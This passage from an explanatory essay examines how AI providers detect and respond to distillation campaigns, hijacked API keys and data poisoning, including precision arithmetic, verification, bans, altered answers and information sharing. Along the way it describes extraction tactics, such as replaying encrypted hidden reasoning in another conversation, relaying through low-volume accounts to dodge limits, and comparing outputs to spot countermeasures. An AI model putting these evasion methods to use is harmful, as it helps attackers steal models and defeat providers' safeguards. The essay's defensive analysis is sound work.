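Attackers benefit if they learn which customers the provider treats more leniently. If all 1,000 campaign accounts pose as automated jobs, the detector catches only 600 of them and precision is 45%. The provider should therefore assign customers to the lenient group based on hard-to-fake evidence, such as a long payment history or a verified contract, as well as their behaviour.

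### Scoring groups of accounts

Judging linked accounts together can reduce false alarms even more. Suppose the million accounts form 20,000 groups of 50, and the campaign consists of 20 of these groups. The provider flags a group only if at least five members trigger the detector. About 45 members of each campaign group will trigger it. If the members of an innocent group trigger it independently, the group has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged. The provider would therefore catch the whole campaign and almost certainly flag no innocent group.

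Members of a real group probably don't behave independently, because whatever links them may also make them behave alike. Colleagues at one company may all use the same template, and a template that sets off the detector for one of them will probably set it off for the rest. If this happens in 0.3% of innocent groups, the provider flags 60 of them along with the 20 campaign groups, and precision is 25%.

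Analysts would still have a much easier job because they would examine 80 groups instead of 3,897 accounts and have more evidence about each group. But the 60 innocent groups contain 3,000 accounts, about as many as the detector wrongly flagged when it judged accounts one at a time. Each mistake affects 50 colleagues at once, much as Belo's staff all lost access on the same day.

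## What should a provider do when an alert comes?

With a precision of 23%, as in the example of a million accounts, most alerts are false. Some responses are still worthwhile, because they cost an honest customer very little. On average, a response does more good than harm if

probability of attack × harm prevented > probability of innocence × harm done

Suppose a campaign account does $250 of harm if the provider leaves it alone, and a wrongful ban costs an honest customer $1,000 in lost work before the provider reverses it. Asking an honest customer to verify their identity costs them about $5 of time. If 70% of campaign accounts fail the check and lose access, the check prevents an average of $175 of harm per campaign account.

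| Response to one alert | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm done |
|---|---|---|
| Request for verification | 0.23 × $175 = $40 | 0.77 × $5 = $4 |
| Immediate ban | 0.23 × $250 = $58 | 0.77 × $1,000 = $770 |

With these figures, a request for verification is clearly worthwhile but a ban clearly isn't, because the request is justified at a precision of only about 3%, while a ban requires more than 80%.

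Some honest customers will also fail the check, perhaps because they miss the message. If 3% of them do, 630 campaign accounts and about 90 innocent ones will fail. Precision among the accounts that fail is then 87.5%, high enough for the provider to justify a ban. Even if it bans all of them, the average cost to an honest customer is $35, and the expected harm per alert is $27, still less than the $40 it prevents.

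These dollar amounts are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that two of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, the dataset used to teach the open model Olmo 3 to follow instructions contained 20 billion tokens. But the average account in the February campaigns sent only about 670 exchanges, which would supply less than a thousandth of that dataset. A provider therefore prevents little harm by banning one account, but can prevent a great deal by banning the whole network.

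Copying hurts the provider, while a wrongful ban mostly hurts the customer, so a provider that counts only its own losses will ban too readily. Commercial pressure, however, discourages bans. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

### From watching to banning

The same response can suit one kind of attack and be useless or harmful against another.

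| Response | Model extraction | Hijacked account | Suspected poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch longer | Reveals more of the network, but copying continues | The owner keeps paying | Safe if the data stays out of training |
| Ask for verification | Exposes many false identities | Confirms whether the owner made the requests | Shows where a contributor got the data |
| Slow the account | Hinders heavy users only | Limits the bill | Limits how much one person can contribute |
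| Revoke a key | The attacker creates another | Usually the best way to stop the theft | Stops contributions through that key |
| Withhold some outputs | Protects the most valuable material | Protects the owner's stored data | Stops harmful answers on the affected topic |
| Ban | Works best on a whole network | Punishes the victim | Stops the contributor but doesn't repair the model |

Watching an extraction campaign can be useful. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign early, so it could follow the work from data collection to the launch of the new model. But at the rate Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in July, another week of watching would have given away six million exchanges.

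Slowing accounts works only if each one sends many requests. A limit of 100 requests a day would have cut the busiest Alibaba accounts from about 860 to 100, but it would not have affected the Moonshot relay's accounts, which sent six a day.

Verification is most useful where false identities are common. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes attackers most often used to open fraudulent accounts. Honest researchers also use these routes, so some of the extra checks fall on people whom detectors already tend to flag.

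A provider can also respond to a first alert with a more careful test. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes this approach for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. A high rate of false alarms from the first classifier is acceptable because each one leads only to a second check.

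When an intruder is using an account, waiting costs the owner money, and METR's thief spent about $1,200 an hour. Revoking the key stops the theft but may also stop the owner's product. If the provider isn't sure, it can reject requests that don't fit the key's usual pattern, such as those from new countries or for new models, and keep serving the rest. Meanwhile it should contact the owner at an address that was on file before the suspicious activity began, because an intruder may have changed the current one.

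If the provider suspects poisoning, it can quarantine the data, keeping it out of training without deleting it. Quarantining 10,000 of 10 million examples removes only 0.1% of the data from training, so it is worthwhile even if most suspicions are wrong. The quarantined examples also remain available as evidence.

Rolling back to an earlier model is a much bigger step, because every customer loses the improvements made since then. It makes sense only if the current model does real harm and the earlier one doesn't show the same fault on the same prompts, since a backdoor may have been in both versions for months. The provider should decide in advance who can order a rollback. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*, a law firm's summary of official advice on securing AI data, similarly recommends that organisations update their response plans for risks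 such as maliciously modified data.

### Protecting hidden reasoning

A provider can avoid some of these decisions by making its most valuable outputs harder for anyone to extract. Some services send an encrypted copy of the model's hidden reasoning to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so the provider doesn't have to store it. Tom's Hardware reports that operators in the July campaign against OpenAI copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out. OpenAI closed a route that let people replay another user's reasoning, and it now holds back streamed text that might reveal hidden reasoning. Few honest customers need to move reasoning between accounts, so blocking this for everyone does little harm.

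Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that copyists harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three parts:

- Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts.
- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract it.
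- Persistent abusers face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that copyists now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That figure doesn't cover ordinary answers, which copyists may still be collecting in large numbers. Anthropic can also measure only the extraction it recognises. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques.

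It is also unclear how much a copyist loses without the reasoning. OKdiario describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The first copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the second saw only what a user would see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the first copy usually did better. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power tested, and with less, the second copy did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills, but the experiment suggests that a copyist can learn a lot from ordinary outputs.

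Anthropic's measures also cause problems for honest customers. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software, and that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the model generated no answer. Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to requests, a customer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to ten blocked and might have to pay for some of them. The charges also do little to deter someone with a stolen key, because the key's owner gets the bill.

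### Secretly altered answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation. MeriTalk reports that the aim is to make the extracted outputs less valuable.

The main argument for altering answers instead of banning the account is that a ban warns the attacker. Their software detects the block and switches to another route, whereas an altered answer gives no obvious sign of the change. The attacker may go on paying for poor training data. If they discover the alterations later, they may have to throw away good answers too, because they won't know when the bad ones began.

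However, the changes must be large enough to damage the copy but small enough to escape notice. The agencies say the accused companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A copyist could send the same prompts through a suspected account and a clean one, then use a test like Gao and colleagues', which needed only about 250 answers, to compare the results. Programming answers are even easier to check, because the copyist can run the code and discard whatever fails.

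There is little public evidence of how well altered answers work. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make a student model worse, so altered answers could do real damage. But if experts can't predict which outputs will do this, a provider will struggle to design a subtle change that does it reliably. Anthropic's October figures measure how much reasoning copyists obtained, not how altered answers affected the copyists' models.

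The harm to innocent customers is easier to foresee. If the provider altered its answers after every alert in the example, 2,997 honest customers and 900 campaign accounts would receive altered answers. A researcher might publish a false score for the model, and a programmer might put faulty code into a product. A customer who loses access at least knows that something is wrong and can appeal. If altered answers cost a customer $20 a day, after 50 days they would have cost as much as the wrongful ban, and the customer still wouldn't know to complain.

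Altered answers can reach innocent people even when the provider has identified the attacker correctly. For example, altering the answers that Moonshot relayed would have affected customers who thought they were using Kimi.

The safest alterations leave the answer correct, for example by shortening the summary of the reasoning behind it. In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making Claude worse for legitimate customers. A provider that alters the substance of its answers should require at least as much evidence as it would for a ban. It should also exclude subjects such as medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone, and set a date by which it will either ban the account or restore normal answers. It also needs to record every alteration, or its engineers may mistake the resulting complaints for a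 fault in the model.

### Notice and appeal

A warning gives an honest customer a chance to correct a mistake. In September 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to people who asked its new o1 models about their hidden reasoning. According to PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*, the emails said that users could lose access to the models after further violations. One user reported a warning for writing the words "reasoning trace". Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, got one for telling the model not to reveal anything about its reasoning trace. The filter had apparently reacted to the phrase regardless of what the user wanted. The warnings allowed these users to work out the cause and avoid the phrase, but an attacker could use them in the same way.

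This is a reason to keep notices vague, but a notice as vague as the one Belo received doesn't tell a customer what to respond to. A provider could name the type of behaviour, such as thousands of near-identical prompts, without revealing the threshold. It could then ask for evidence that the detector doesn't have, such as a contract or a description of the project.

Faster appeals make suspensions easier to justify. Suppose the $1,000 cost of a wrongful ban builds up evenly over 15 hours, about as long as Belo waited. If the provider reviewed each appeal within an hour, the cost would fall to about $67 and the precision needed to justify a suspension would fall from 80% to 21%, so a suspension would be just worthwhile at the original 23% precision. This works only if reviewers can tell honest customers from attackers, who may appeal too. Anthropic accepts appeals, but its published figures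 don't show how long users wait for a decision.

### Sharing what one company has found

Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI shared its findings about the July campaign through the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. Anthropic also passes technical indicators to the authorities. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information on preventing adversarial distillation.

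Sharing information between companies is most useful against a campaign spread too thinly for any one of them to notice. If one company confirms that 250 accounts belong to the campaign, it can pass on the template they used, which need not identify anyone. The others can then search their own traffic for that template, even if each account sends only a few requests.

Network addresses, payment details and full prompts are more sensitive, because they can identify innocent customers. Companies can exchange hashes of this data instead, which are meant to be recognisable only to a company that already holds the same record. But hashing gives little protection to IPv4 addresses, the older and still common format, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer can hash them all to find a match. A neutral body that matches records using a secret key would protect customers better.

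Sharing also raises concerns about competition, because the companies that decide whom to report sell rival products. A joint blacklist could shut a small developer out of every leading model for breaking one company's rules, even if other companies allow the same conduct. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that OpenAI and some others offer distillation tools to business customers. The law is also unsettled. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that ordinary outputs are hard to protect as trade secrets because anyone with an account can obtain them. It considers the claim stronger when someone makes unusual efforts to obtain outputs, such as coordinating proxy accounts. Someone listed as a thief in a shared record may therefore have only breached a contract.

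### How a wrong label spreads

Suppose company A's detector flags an innocent customer. Given the alert, the odds that the customer is an attacker are about 1 to 3.3, but A shares the customer's network address under the label "distillation". Company B bans the customer because of the label and reports the ban back to A. If A treats this report as the result of a second, equally good detector, it multiplies the odds by 300 again and gets 90 to 1, or a 99% probability. The probability should still be 23%, because B's ban added no new evidence.

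Each shared record should name the company that made the original observation and describe the evidence, so that others count the observation only once. A company that receives a label can use it as a reason to ask for verification, but should look for evidence in its own traffic before it bans anyone.

The label should also go no further than the evidence. OpenAI linked only a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. If a shared list had named Moonshot as the operator of all 15,000 accounts, anyone wrongly included in the wider group could have lost access to several companies' models and been suspected of working for a company that US officials had threatened with sanctions.

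Labels on network addresses need an expiry date, particularly for addresses from residential proxies, because an internet provider may later assign the same address to another household. When an appeal succeeds, the company that created the label has to notify everyone who received it, and those recipients have to notify anyone they passed it to. Otherwise the customer may have to appeal to companies that never saw the original evidence and can't tell that the label was wrong.
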